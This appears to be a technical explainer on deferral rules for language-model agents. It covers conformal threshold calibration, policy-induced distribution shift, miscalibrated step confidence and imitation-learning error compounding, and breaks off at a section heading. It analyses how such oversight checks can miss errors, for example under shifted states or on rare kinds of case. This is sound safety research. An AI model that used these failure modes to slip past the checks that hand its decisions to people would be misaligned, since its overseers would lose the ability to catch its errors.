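# When an Agent's Own Actions Invalidate Its Deferral Threshold

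## What is an offline-calibrated deferral rule, and what does its guarantee assume?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. Some of those actions will be wrong, and a few will be hard to undo. Developers can guard against this with a deferral rule, which passes a decision to a person or a stronger model when a score crosses a threshold. They usually choose the threshold before deploying the rule, using logged records of states, actions and outcomes. Offline calibration means choosing the threshold so that the rule meets a stated error rate or deferral rate on data like these records.

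Suppose a coding assistant can ask its user before it edits a project's files. At each step it is in a state, which for a language model includes the whole history in its context (the request, the files it has opened and its edits so far). Its policy, meaning the model with its prompt and tools, uses that state to propose an action, such as deleting a function that looks unused. A separate calculation gives the proposal an uncertainty score, which is meant to be higher when the proposal is more likely to be wrong. If the score is below the threshold, the assistant makes the edit. Otherwise it shows the edit to the user and does what the user decides. Either way, the next step starts from the changed project and a longer history.

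*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) builds this loop with a large language model in the user's place. A small, cheap model proposes each action in text-based household tasks and grid-world games, and the large model takes over any step whose score exceeds the threshold. The score comes from the probabilities the small model gave to the tokens (word fragments) in its output. The combined system matched the large model working alone while handing over about 15% of decisions.

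The scores are only moderately informative. On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled right or wrong, the best score would rank a random wrong step above a random right one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking an agent how confident it feels is not clearly better. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. How developers set the threshold therefore matters a good deal.

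### A threshold from costs

Suppose the agent can estimate the probability p that its proposal is right. Let a question to the user have a loss of c, a wrong edit a larger loss of w, and a right edit no loss. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − p)w, so the agent should ask when c < (1 − p)w, or equivalently when p < 1 − c/w. If a question takes the user one minute and a wrong edit takes four minutes to repair, the agent should ask whenever p is below 75%. If the repair takes forty minutes, the threshold rises to 97.5%.

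The derivation uses the true p, but the agent has only an estimate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) works out the effect of a constant bias μ. The agent asks when p + μ < 1 − c/w, which is the same as applying a threshold of 1 − c/w − μ to the true p. If the threshold is 75% and the estimate is ten points too high, the assistant acts on every proposal whose true chance of being right is above 65%. It therefore acts on a proposal with a 70% chance, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 minutes, when a question would have taken one minute. The paper proves that expected loss rises as the bias grows in either direction, since an overconfident agent makes more mistakes that the user has to repair and an underconfident one asks more unnecessary questions.

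They also measured what eight language models do when they face this choice. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan, and in a second turn either implemented its prediction or escalated it to a person. For the main comparison, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple decision-tree rule on cases of that kind. They plotted escalation rates against this accuracy to find the point at which a model escalates half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at 100% accuracy. All eight models predate the current frontier, so the variation between them matters more than any single figure.

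The accuracy line was then removed, and each model's escalation rate was used to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. That estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. A constant μ understates how much these errors vary. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loan applications to 27 points too high on one group of online comments, so no single shift of the threshold would correct them.

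Stating the cost ratio and letting the model reason at length together raised the share of cost-optimal choices from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation raised its share to nearly 100%, even on a film-rating dataset absent from its training. But the fine-tuned model relied on the prompt for its accuracy figure. When the prompt omitted that figure, the model made one up, typically 75% to 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when errors were four times as costly as questions. It had learned to calculate expected costs but not to estimate how often it was wrong. The tasks were also single yes-or-no predictions with fixed, known costs, and few people who hand their files to an assistant could state w in advance.

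### A threshold from logged mistakes

Developers can set the threshold from the mistakes in the log, without using probabilities. A reviewer first marks which of the assistant's logged proposals were wrong. The developers collect the uncertainty scores of those n wrong proposals and pick a tolerated miss rate α. They compute k, the whole part of (n + 1)α, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score. The assistant acts only on proposals that score strictly below the threshold. Statisticians call this split conformal calibration, because the cases that set the threshold are separate from the cases that trained the model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) states the rule in this form for a robot that checks each planned movement before making it.

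With 99 wrong proposals and α = 10%, (n + 1)α is 10, so the threshold is the tenth smallest score. The assistant acts on a new wrong proposal only if its score is below that threshold, which would place it among the ten lowest of the 100 scores, old and new. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the chance that the assistant acts is 10 in 100. Ties can only lower this chance, because the score must be strictly below the threshold.

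The "+ 1" counts the new case, and it also sets a minimum size for the log. A 1% guarantee requires at least 99 wrong proposals. With 98, k is zero and the assistant has to ask about everything. This requirement is still modest. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a closely related rule to tune warning systems for drivers and robots, and they estimated that a 5% miss rate requires about 30 unsafe examples.

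The cases that supply the scores determine what the bound covers. In its main comparison, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates on successful robot episodes. This limits the chance of a false alarm during a success, but not the chance of missing a failure. Piatrashyn and colleagues instead choose the threshold that would have sent a set average number of steps per logged episode to the large model. This controls how often the agent defers, at least on the logged episodes, but doesn't limit how often it makes mistakes.

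### What the percentage counts

A 10% miss rate means that the rule lets through 10% of wrong proposals, not that 10% of the assistant's edits are wrong. Suppose the rule catches 90% of wrong proposals and also stops 20% of right ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 proposals, first with 100 wrong ones and then with 400.

| Measure | Definition | 100 wrong | 400 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | wrong proposals not deferred, as a share of all wrong proposals | 10% | 10% |
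| Selective risk | wrong actions, as a share of actions taken without deferring | 1.4% | 7.7% |
| Deferral rate | deferred proposals, as a share of all proposals | 27% | 48% |
| Executed-error rate | wrong proposals not deferred, as a share of all proposals | 1% | 4% |

The conformal argument above applies only to the first row. If the assistant moves to harder files and makes four times as many mistakes, the miss rate can stay the same while the share of bad edits the user sees rises more than fivefold.

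*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) bounds one row of the table but describes its guarantee as another. The system guards an agent that operates a phone, and at each step it either executes the proposed tap or abstains. Feng and colleagues set its threshold with a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which extends the conformal guarantee to the expected value of any loss that moves in one direction as the threshold rises. This bounds the bottom row, the share of all proposals that are both executed and harmful. However, they describe a 1% budget as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which is selective risk. If the agent executes only a fifth of its proposals, harmful actions that make up 1% of proposals can be 5% of executed actions. Selective risk is harder to bound because its numerator and denominator both change with the threshold, so the ratio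 need not move in one direction.

Conformal methods more often guarantee coverage, the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome. *SafeCommit* (2026) turns coverage into a deferral rule. Its agent keeps a set of possible worlds that includes the real one with probability at least 1 − α, and it acts only when the action is safe in every world in the set. The agent can therefore take an unsafe action only if the set omits the real world, which happens with probability at most α. Like the budget in *CORA*, α limits unsafe actions as a share of all cases, including those the agent hands over.

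### What the argument needs, and what it leaves open

The rank argument assumes that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that calibration and deployment cases could be put in any order without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it, and some dependent data can too. Luo and colleagues point out that successive moments of one car journey resemble each other, yet any single moment can still be exchangeable with a log that samples moments from many journeys. Mootz and colleagues similarly took one dangerous action from each of 598 episodes to build their calibration set and, for a 2% miss rate, used the eleventh smallest score as the threshold. Ninety-nine wrong edits from three long sessions would be a much weaker basis for calibration.

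The score also has to stay fixed. *SafeCommit* requires developers to settle the prompt wording and the score weights before they use the calibration cases. A developer who tries several prompts on the 99 wrong edits and keeps the best one has used those edits for training, so the new case is no longer interchangeable with them.

The guarantee doesn't require a good model, because a rule with a poor score can still meet its target miss rate by deferring more often. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice. They calibrated two failure predictors on 50 logged spills with a tolerated miss rate of 12%. One used only a camera and often failed to foresee spills, while the other also used a touch sensor. In 50 new trials with a full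 bottle, the robot spilled 7 times (14%) with each predictor, which is compatible with the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only system stopped the robot in 82% of trials and the one with touch in 40%.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over cases and calibration samples. A developer normally has only one log, which yields one threshold, and that threshold's true miss rate may be above 10%. If the scores are independent draws without ties, this rate is distributed like the tenth smallest of 99 uniform random points between 0 and 1. It averages 10%, but about one log in seventeen would give a threshold that misses more than 15% of wrong proposals.

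A rule can meet its target on average and still fail often on one kind of case. In a simulation by Mootz and colleagues, a planner pushes a ball through a maze, and a filter brakes when a push looks dangerous. The maze contains a block that is visible only to the camera. One version of the filter relied on an internal representation that omitted the block. Calibrated to accept 2% of dangerous pushes, it accepted 1.8% of them overall but 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. A version with its own encoder, trained on the safety labels, accepted 2.1% and 2.9%, respectively. Both met the overall target, within sampling error. Similarly, the assistant could meet its 10% target overall and still accept most of its bad edits to one rare kind of file.

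Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face two collisions, but much more to a company with a large fleet. An agent's user is more like the company, because one session can contain many wrong proposals. Lin and colleagues found in real agent traces that errors at different steps of a run are correlated.

### Who was acting when the log was made

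Exchangeability is an assumption about how the cases were generated, and the steps in an agent's log were generated by whatever was acting at the time. In *ReDAct*, the small model acted alone, so every logged state followed from its own earlier actions. Feng and colleagues ran fixed base policies on a phone. Mootz and colleagues logged random pushes in a maze, and they leave extending their bound to the pushes a planner would propose for future work.

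Kim and colleagues came closest to matching the logged data to deployment. The calibrated system guarded the same policy that had produced their 50 calibration spills, and they ended each trial at the first spill or the first time the fallback took over. Their 14% is therefore fair evidence for the rank argument under conditions that suit it, but it doesn't cover the steps after a fallback, where an editing assistant spends much of its session. After a fallback, the user's answer enters the history, and the next proposal starts from a state that the logged policy might never have reached on its own.

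## How do an agent's own actions change the states its threshold must judge?

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, split the probability of a logged case into three factors:

P(state, action, outcome) = d(state) × π(action | state) × K(outcome | state, action)

Here d is the state occupancy, or how often each state comes up under a given policy and deferral rule. π is the policy's probability of choosing the action in that state, and K is the environment's probability of the outcome given that state and action. For a deferral rule, the action is the agent's proposal and the outcome is whether that proposal is wrong. For the coding assistant, K would include the chance that deleting a particular function from a particular version of the project is a mistake.

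If developers change the policy but not the environment, K stays the same. At the first step only π can differ, because the session starts from the same project under either policy. From the second step on, d can differ too, because later states depend on earlier actions. A policy-induced shift is a change in occupancy caused by the agent's own policy or deferral rule while the environment stays the same. The error rate that developers calculate from a log averages K over the logged d and π, so it can be wrong in deployment even if every probability in K was right.

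Mittal and Gupta show how large the effect can be with a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next. They kept the model fixed and resampled 192 recorded movements of a real arm so that calibration cases favoured small movements and test cases favoured large ones, which the model predicts less well. Prediction sets with a target coverage of 90% reached 90.2% without a shift and 55.0% under the strongest one. Resampling a fixed pool isolates the effect of changing the mix of cases, but it doesn't show how large a shift a working robot would produce.

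### Where the shift comes from

The most obvious cause of a change in states is a new policy. When developers upgrade the model, rewrite the prompt or add a tool, the agent starts to make different proposals and reach different states. If the uncertainty score comes from the model's token probabilities, a model upgrade also replaces the score, so the old threshold applies to a different quantity.

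*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) bounds a predictor's worst-case error under a new policy using its training error and the occupancy ratio, which compares how often the new and old policies reach the same history. If the new policy reaches some state eight times as often as the old one did, an average error of 1% on the log can become 8% when all of the error falls in that state. The paper's deferral result also requires a margin, because the learned rule is guaranteed to agree with the ideal one only when the quantity they compare with the threshold is far enough from it.

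Some states may be missing from the log. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) defines a "blind-spot mass", the share of deployment steps that fall in states with fewer than a chosen number of logged visits. It also defines this share for state-action pairs, because an agent must choose an action as well as recognise its state. But it estimates how often each state occurs in deployment from the log, so the estimate leaves out states that only a new policy would reach.

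A shift also occurs when an agent takes over work that a person used to do. Developers who have only records of human work can run the assistant silently alongside the person and log what it would have proposed. The proposals then reflect the assistant's policy, but the person's actions still determine the states. If the assistant proposes deleting the wrong function, the person doesn't delete it and the next logged state is a working project, so the log includes the mistake but not its consequences.

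Collecting training data in the closed loop, where the agent's actions and deferrals affect later states, is the obvious remedy, but it may make some methods worse. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) studies robots that act on a user's behalf when a predicted probability passes a threshold, and whose actions change the data they later learn from. A supplementary experiment compared training in this loop with training on data free of robot actions, with both evaluated in the loop. Two of the three methods did worse when trained in the loop, losing 7.6% and 5.3% in net user actions saved. The third, which has a mechanism for continual learning, did better.

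Finally, deferral changes later states, even when the agent made its own log. The agent still proposes the same actions in any given state, but a person or a stronger model now chooses some of the actions that are executed. In *ReDAct*, the large model reasons from scratch when it takes over a step, and Piatrashyn and colleagues acknowledge that its involvement changes the distribution of uncertainty scores at later steps. Deferral can make the next edit easier, as when a user restores a deleted function. It can also leave the agent in an unfamiliar state, as when the user rewrites the whole file in a style that no logged session contains.

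| Change, with the environment fixed | Occupancy d | Proposals π | Outcomes K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new policy replaces the logged one | changes after the first step | change | same |
| The agent takes over, and the log holds a person's actions | changes after the first step | change | same |
| The agent takes over, and the log holds its silent proposals | changes after the first step | same | same |
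| Developers switch deferral on | changes after the first deferral | same | same |

### A worked example

Suppose the coding assistant is off track when an earlier bad edit has left it working from a false picture of the project, and on track otherwise. In the log, 2% of steps are off track. The deferral rule accepts 95% of on-track proposals and 90% of off-track ones. The score therefore barely changes when the assistant is off track, even though the share of accepted proposals that are wrong rises from 2% to 50%.

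In an example log of 10,000 steps, 9,800 are on track and 200 are off track. The rule accepts 9,310 of the on-track steps, including about 186 wrong ones, and 180 of the off-track steps, including 90 wrong ones. The selective risk is 276/9,490, or 2.9%, so developers who tolerate 3% would deploy the assistant.

In deployment, an accepted error on track takes the assistant off track, and only a deferral brings it back, because the user then sees the damage and repairs it. An on-track step therefore leads off track with probability 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and an off-track step leads back with probability 0.10. In the long run the two flows must balance. If q is the off-track share, then (1 − q) × 0.019 = q × 0.10, which gives q = 0.019/0.119, or 16%. The assistant stays on track for about 53 steps at a time and then off track for ten. Its selective risk is now

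(0.84 × 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.90 × 0.50) / (0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.90) = 9.3%.

The model, threshold and environment are unchanged. The log could have come from sessions in which a reviewer watched every step. To keep the off-track share at 2% with the same 0.019 chance of going off track, the reviewer would have to repair about 93% of off-track states by the next step. In deployment, the rule calls for help in only 10% of off-track states.

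The deferral rate gives little warning, since it rises only from 5.1% to 5.8%. A short trial would also look better than the long run: starting on track, the chance of being off track is 7.5% after five steps and 14.7% after twenty. (Imitation learning theory asks how quickly errors grow with the length of a run.)

The miss rate also rises, because the extra mistakes come from a state in which the rule catches very few. Even if every deferred proposal were wrong, the miss rate would go from 35% in the log to 60% in deployment. In the earlier example of harder files, the miss rate could stay the same because the rule caught the same share of a larger number of mistakes.

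### When the old threshold becomes too cautious

The shift can also go the other way. Suppose the log comes from episodes in which the assistant acted alone, and 40% of its steps were off track because nobody stepped in. The rule treats on-track proposals as before, but this time the score distinguishes off-track proposals from on-track ones. The rule accepts only 10% of the off-track proposals, and half of those it accepts are wrong. On the log, its selective risk is 5.1% and it defers 39% of steps.

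Once deferral is on, an off-track step leads back on track with probability 0.90, and the off-track share falls to 0.019/0.919, or 2.1%. Selective risk also falls to 2.1%, and the deferral rate falls to 6.8%.

| | Score misses trouble: log | Deployment | Score detects trouble: log | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-track share | 2% | 16% | 40% | 2.1% |
| Deferral rate | 5.1% | 5.8% | 39% | 6.8% |
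| Selective risk | 2.9% | 9.3% | 5.1% | 2.1% |

Developers who had accepted a 5% selective risk now have a threshold that makes the agent ask more questions than it needs to. They could loosen the threshold, although that would change the occupancy again.

Piatrashyn and colleagues' log also came from an agent acting alone. They report only a slight difference between the expected and actual number of calls to the large model, and they consider the effect mild in practice. Their episodes were at most 50 steps long. The effect is much larger in the two-state example, partly because I chose its figures to make it large.

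### When the same score comes to mean something else

K stays fixed only if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. A developer's log may leave out the history and record only the score, the proposed edit and the current file. Suppose it records even less, just the score and whether the proposal was wrong. In the first version of the example, proposals scoring below the threshold had a 2.9% chance of being wrong in the log but have a 9.3% chance in deployment. The environment would seem to have changed to someone looking at those records.

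The reason is that the chance of error at a given score is an average over the histories that could have led to it:

P(wrong | score) = sum over histories h of P(h | score) × P(wrong | score, h)

The last term can stay fixed while the policy changes P(h | score). Almost all low scores used to come from on-track sessions, but now many come from off-track ones.

The kind of problem the developers face therefore depends on whether the log records the relevant history. If it does, they have a covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the outcome probabilities for each input stay the same. They could then use density ratios, which a later section explains, to give more weight to the logged off-track steps. If the log omits that history, no weighting of the scores alone can turn 2.9% into 9.3% at the same score. Mittal and Gupta therefore require the weights to depend on variables that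 are available before the outcome and keep the environment's mechanism stable. An agent can also lose some of those variables from its own state when it shortens its old context to save space.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Research on language-model agents has begun to separate these effects. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and sorted the uncertainty they address into five sources. Ambiguity in the task and gaps in the model's knowledge also affect single answers. Agents add unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate from earlier steps, and uncertainty inherited from other agents. An agent should ask the user about an unclear request but search or defer when it lacks a fact, so a single score isn't enough to choose the right response. Policy-induced shift works mainly through the accumulated errors.

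Lin and colleagues also show that good confidence at each step need not give good confidence in the whole run. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the steps with a score of 70% are right. Imagine a run of two steps that succeeds only if both do, with the outcome of each step fixed by the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. A confidence of one half is perfectly calibrated for every step in both cases, and multiplying the two gives one quarter, which is wrong both times. In general, for success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the steps, the chance that both succeed is

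p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

They measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps across 134 games. An expert planner labeled a step as right if it didn't lengthen the remaining plan. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a prediction that 49% of runs would be error-free to that point, but 62% were. Over all 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Errors clustered in some runs, as one would expect if the agent has something like an off-track state.

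When errors bunch together, multiplying average success rates gives too pessimistic an estimate for the whole chain, but multiplying the agent's stated confidences can give one that is far too optimistic. A separate test used chains of four unrelated questions and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.16–0.20 for single steps to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence at single steps contributed 0.468 to the overestimate, and dependence between steps contributed only 0.048. Unrelated questions leave little room for dependence, however, so this comparison probably understates its role in real agents.

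The assumption that only a deferral leads back on track did not always hold in the ALFWorld runs. In the 201 episodes where Qwen3.5-9B made an error, the first error came about a third of the way through, at a stated confidence of 86%. In 60% of these episodes, the remaining plan later shrank back to its length before the error without outside help, but only 10% went on to succeed. Llama-3.1-8B was similar, with 63% recovering and 8% succeeding. Real agents recover more often than the assistant in the example, but by then they have used much of their step budget.

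### Depth and difficulty in pooled scores

A confidence score can look informative in a log for reasons that don't help a deferral rule. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked an agent at every step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. Its confidence might be higher in successful attempts because the task was easy, because of how far the attempt had got, or because the attempt itself was going well. Only the last reason helps show which of two attempts at the same task needs help.

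Hathidara separated the three by comparing only certain steps. Each figure below is the probability that a step from a successful attempt has a higher score than one from a failed attempt, so 0.5 is chance. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B without training for this purpose, attempted 128 ALFWorld tasks.

| Comparison | Agent's confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, pooled | 0.740 | 0.817 |
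| First three steps, pooled | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| First three steps, between tasks | 0.825 | – |
| First three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.606 | – |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | 0.633 | – |

Over all steps, a rule that gives later steps a lower score predicts success better than the agent's confidence does. Failed attempts tend to run towards the step limit while successful ones finish early, so a late step is likely to belong to a failure. Successful attempts therefore contribute few steps: 20% of the attempts succeeded, but they contained only about 6% of the steps. In Lin and colleagues' run of Llama-3.1-8B, 32% of episodes succeeded, and they contained 11% of the steps. A threshold fitted to pooled steps is thus fitted mostly to long failures, and a deferral rule that rescued or shortened those failures would change the mix of steps it was fitted to.

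Hathidara then trained the agent by comparing its confidence at each step with the final outcome of its own attempts. Four versions of the reward raised the pooled figure for the first three steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for a control that rewarded only the correct output format. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of that fall came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded, since its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent didn't get detectably better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. It had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, which is useful for choosing tasks but much less useful for deciding when to interrupt one.

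In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the comparison between attempts at the same task did improve by 0.070 over the first three steps. But the trained agent also stated its confidence in the required format more often, and Hathidara couldn't separate that effect from better calibration. Each version of the reward had only one training run, and the same-task comparisons in ALFWorld used at most 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

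Scoring whole runs can also improve calibration without much improving discrimination. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that confidence at the last step can hide an earlier mistake. They fitted a simple logistic model to 48 features of the token probabilities across the run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the calibration error was 0.686 for last-step confidence, 0.436 after a standard rescaling and 0.031 for their best model. The probability of ranking a successful run above a failed one was 0.628 with the rescaled confidence and only 0.644 with their best model. In this form the method also needs a finished run, so it can't be used to decide whether to defer during that run.

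Pooling steps can even hide errors that point in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps each. Its stated chance of success was on average 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single correction fitted to all steps reduced the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely reduced the late overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%) but was overconfident at every step, by 24 points early in a run and 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 steps. If a new policy makes more mistakes and so has longer runs, more of its decisions will fall at these late steps, where the score is least reliable.

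## What does imitation learning show about errors that grow along a trajectory?

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, which may be a person or a slow but reliable program. The expert performs the task, and developers fit a learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Training that stops there is called behaviour cloning. Its log, like any record of human work, leaves out the states that follow the learner's own mistakes. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have studied how much this harms performance since at least 2010.

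### How one error becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of cloning can grow with the square of the length of a run. Let ε be the share of the expert's states in which the learner picks a different action from the expert. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The expected total costs then satisfy

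J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

To see why, imagine that the learner and the expert start from the same state and face the same random outcomes. Their runs are identical until the learner first picks a different action. Until then the learner is in the expert's states, so the chance that it departs within T steps is at most εT. After that it may be in a state unlike any in the log, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. This adds at most T to the total loss, so the expected increase is at most εT times T, or εT². If each error instead added a loss of 1 and the next step started from a familiar state, the expected increase would be at most εT.

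Suppose ε is 1% and a single error leaves the learner wrong for the rest of the run. Step t is right only if the learner has made no error through step t, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of wrong steps in a run of 50 is therefore the sum of 1 − 0.99^t from t = 1 to 50, which is 10.9. If each error were repaired before the next step, the expected number would be 0.5. The table also gives two cases in between, where a wrong step has a fixed chance of repair before the next one.

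| Steps in the run | Never repaired | 10% chance of repair per step | 50% chance of repair per step | Repaired at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 17.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Without repair, going from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the number of wrong steps by 3.4. With a 10% chance of repair at each step, the number grows by a factor of 2.2, and growth gets closer to linear as runs get longer. This is because an error lasts until the run ends if it can't be repaired, but only about ten steps with a 10% chance of repair, however long the run is. Repair replaces one of the two factors of T with a constant, so one can think of it as shortening the effective horizon.

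The bound allows 25 wrong steps where the unrepaired example has 10.9, so it is loose by a factor of about two. Mistakes can still grow with the square of the number of steps, though. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier example in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. The paper's formula for this example gives 9.4 expected mistakes in 50 steps at the same 1% error rate.

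### Labels on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a learner on the expert's states and actions.
2. The learner runs the task. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions.
3. The expert labels every state in the run with the action it would have taken there.
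4. Developers add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new learner on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

For the coding assistant, an experienced developer would review a session the assistant had run and write down what they would have done at each step, including the steps after the assistant deleted the wrong function. The log would then contain examples of repair, which the silent log described earlier lacks.

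Labels of this kind lead to a bound that is linear in T. Let ε′ be the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert on the states that the learner itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert finishes the run. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. For each step t, it compares a run in which the expert takes over after the learner's first t − 1 steps with one in which the expert takes over after the learner's first t steps. The two runs differ only in who chooses the action at step t, in a state the learner reached by itself. The learner disagrees with the expert there with some probability, and each disagreement adds at most u to the total loss. Summing the differences over all T steps gives an upper bound of uTε′.

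The bound is linear because its error rate, ε′, already includes the errors that compounded, so linearity alone does not mean fewer errors. In the unrepaired example, ε is 1% but ε′ is 10.9/50, or about 22%. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, then u is 1 and the linear bound gives 50 × ε′, the same 10.9 wrong steps as before. DAgger can reduce the 22% because it adds training data from the states where those errors occur, while cloning targets only the 1%.

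The bound also depends on u, which is small if the assistant makes an edit that an expert could undo in two steps. If the assistant deletes the only copy of a dataset, the rest of the session may be lost, in which case u is close to T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

DAgger's guarantee that some policy will reach a low ε′ comes from online learning, where a learner chooses a policy in each round before seeing its loss. The learner's regret is the gap between its average loss over the rounds and the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. With a no-regret method, this gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Ross and colleagues measure each round's loss on the states visited in that round. If regret is small and some single policy would have done well on all the states collected, at least one policy in the sequence must do well on the states it visits.

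The proof needs a no-regret learner, which Ross and colleagues get by assuming that the training loss is bounded and strongly convex. The expert must be able to label any state, and its share of the actions must fall to zero over the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T, even with unlimited runs in each. Large neural networks are trained without a proof that regret will be small, so for language models the theorem is more of a guide than a guarantee. The theorem also guarantees little if no policy in the class fits the expert on all the collected states.

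In a racing game, a policy that Ross and colleagues cloned from an expert kept falling off the track however many expert laps it trained on, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

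The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word one letter at a time and uses its previous guess as a clue. Cloning got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the input, so a mistake changes the next state very little. An agent that carries its whole history in its context is at the other extreme. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) reports that practitioners have often seen policies that take their own previous actions as input do well on held-out data and much worse in use. Language-model agents nearly always take their own previous actions as input.

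### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The εT² bound starts from an error rate per step. Theorists replied in 2024 that one can start from the number of expert runs instead, and that the quadratic penalty is then not inevitable. The simplest version of the argument treats a whole run as one training example. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner chooses from M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. It keeps a candidate that matches the expert at every step of all n logged runs. A candidate that disagrees somewhere in more than a share η of expert runs would pass this test with probability at most (1 − η)^n. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's choice disagrees somewhere in at most a share

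η = ln(M/δ)/n

of the expert's runs. A run with a disagreement costs at most T extra, so the expected extra cost is at most T × ln(M/δ)/n, which is linear in T. With a million candidates, δ = 5% and 1,700 expert runs, η is about 1%, and the extra cost over 50 steps is at most half a step. If the whole run costs at most 1, as when it simply succeeds or fails, T drops out altogether.

The two results are compatible because the same per-step error rate can describe very different runs. If errors occur independently at a rate of 1%, 39.5% of 50-step runs contain at least one. If they all fall in the same 1% of runs, the other 99% have none, and the expected number of wrong steps per run is 0.5 even if no error is repaired. A bound that depends only on ε has to cover the independent case. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested in ALFWorld were between these two cases, since their errors clustered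 in some runs.

The more favourable result holds only if the set of candidate policies includes the expert's policy and does not grow with the length of the run. If the learner fits a separate policy to each step, there are M^T combinations, so ln M becomes T ln M and the quadratic penalty returns. This version of the argument also requires a deterministic expert, and people who edit code are not deterministic. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) also assumes a deterministic expert and states that stochastic policies behave in a fundamentally different way.

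The 2024 argument depends on a clone's error falling as the log grows. A deferral rule's miss rate doesn't fall this way, because offline calibration holds it at its target, say 10%, however large the log is. More data makes the threshold more precise but doesn't make the rule safer, so a developer can't count on a larger log to offset longer runs.

### From copied actions to missed deferrals

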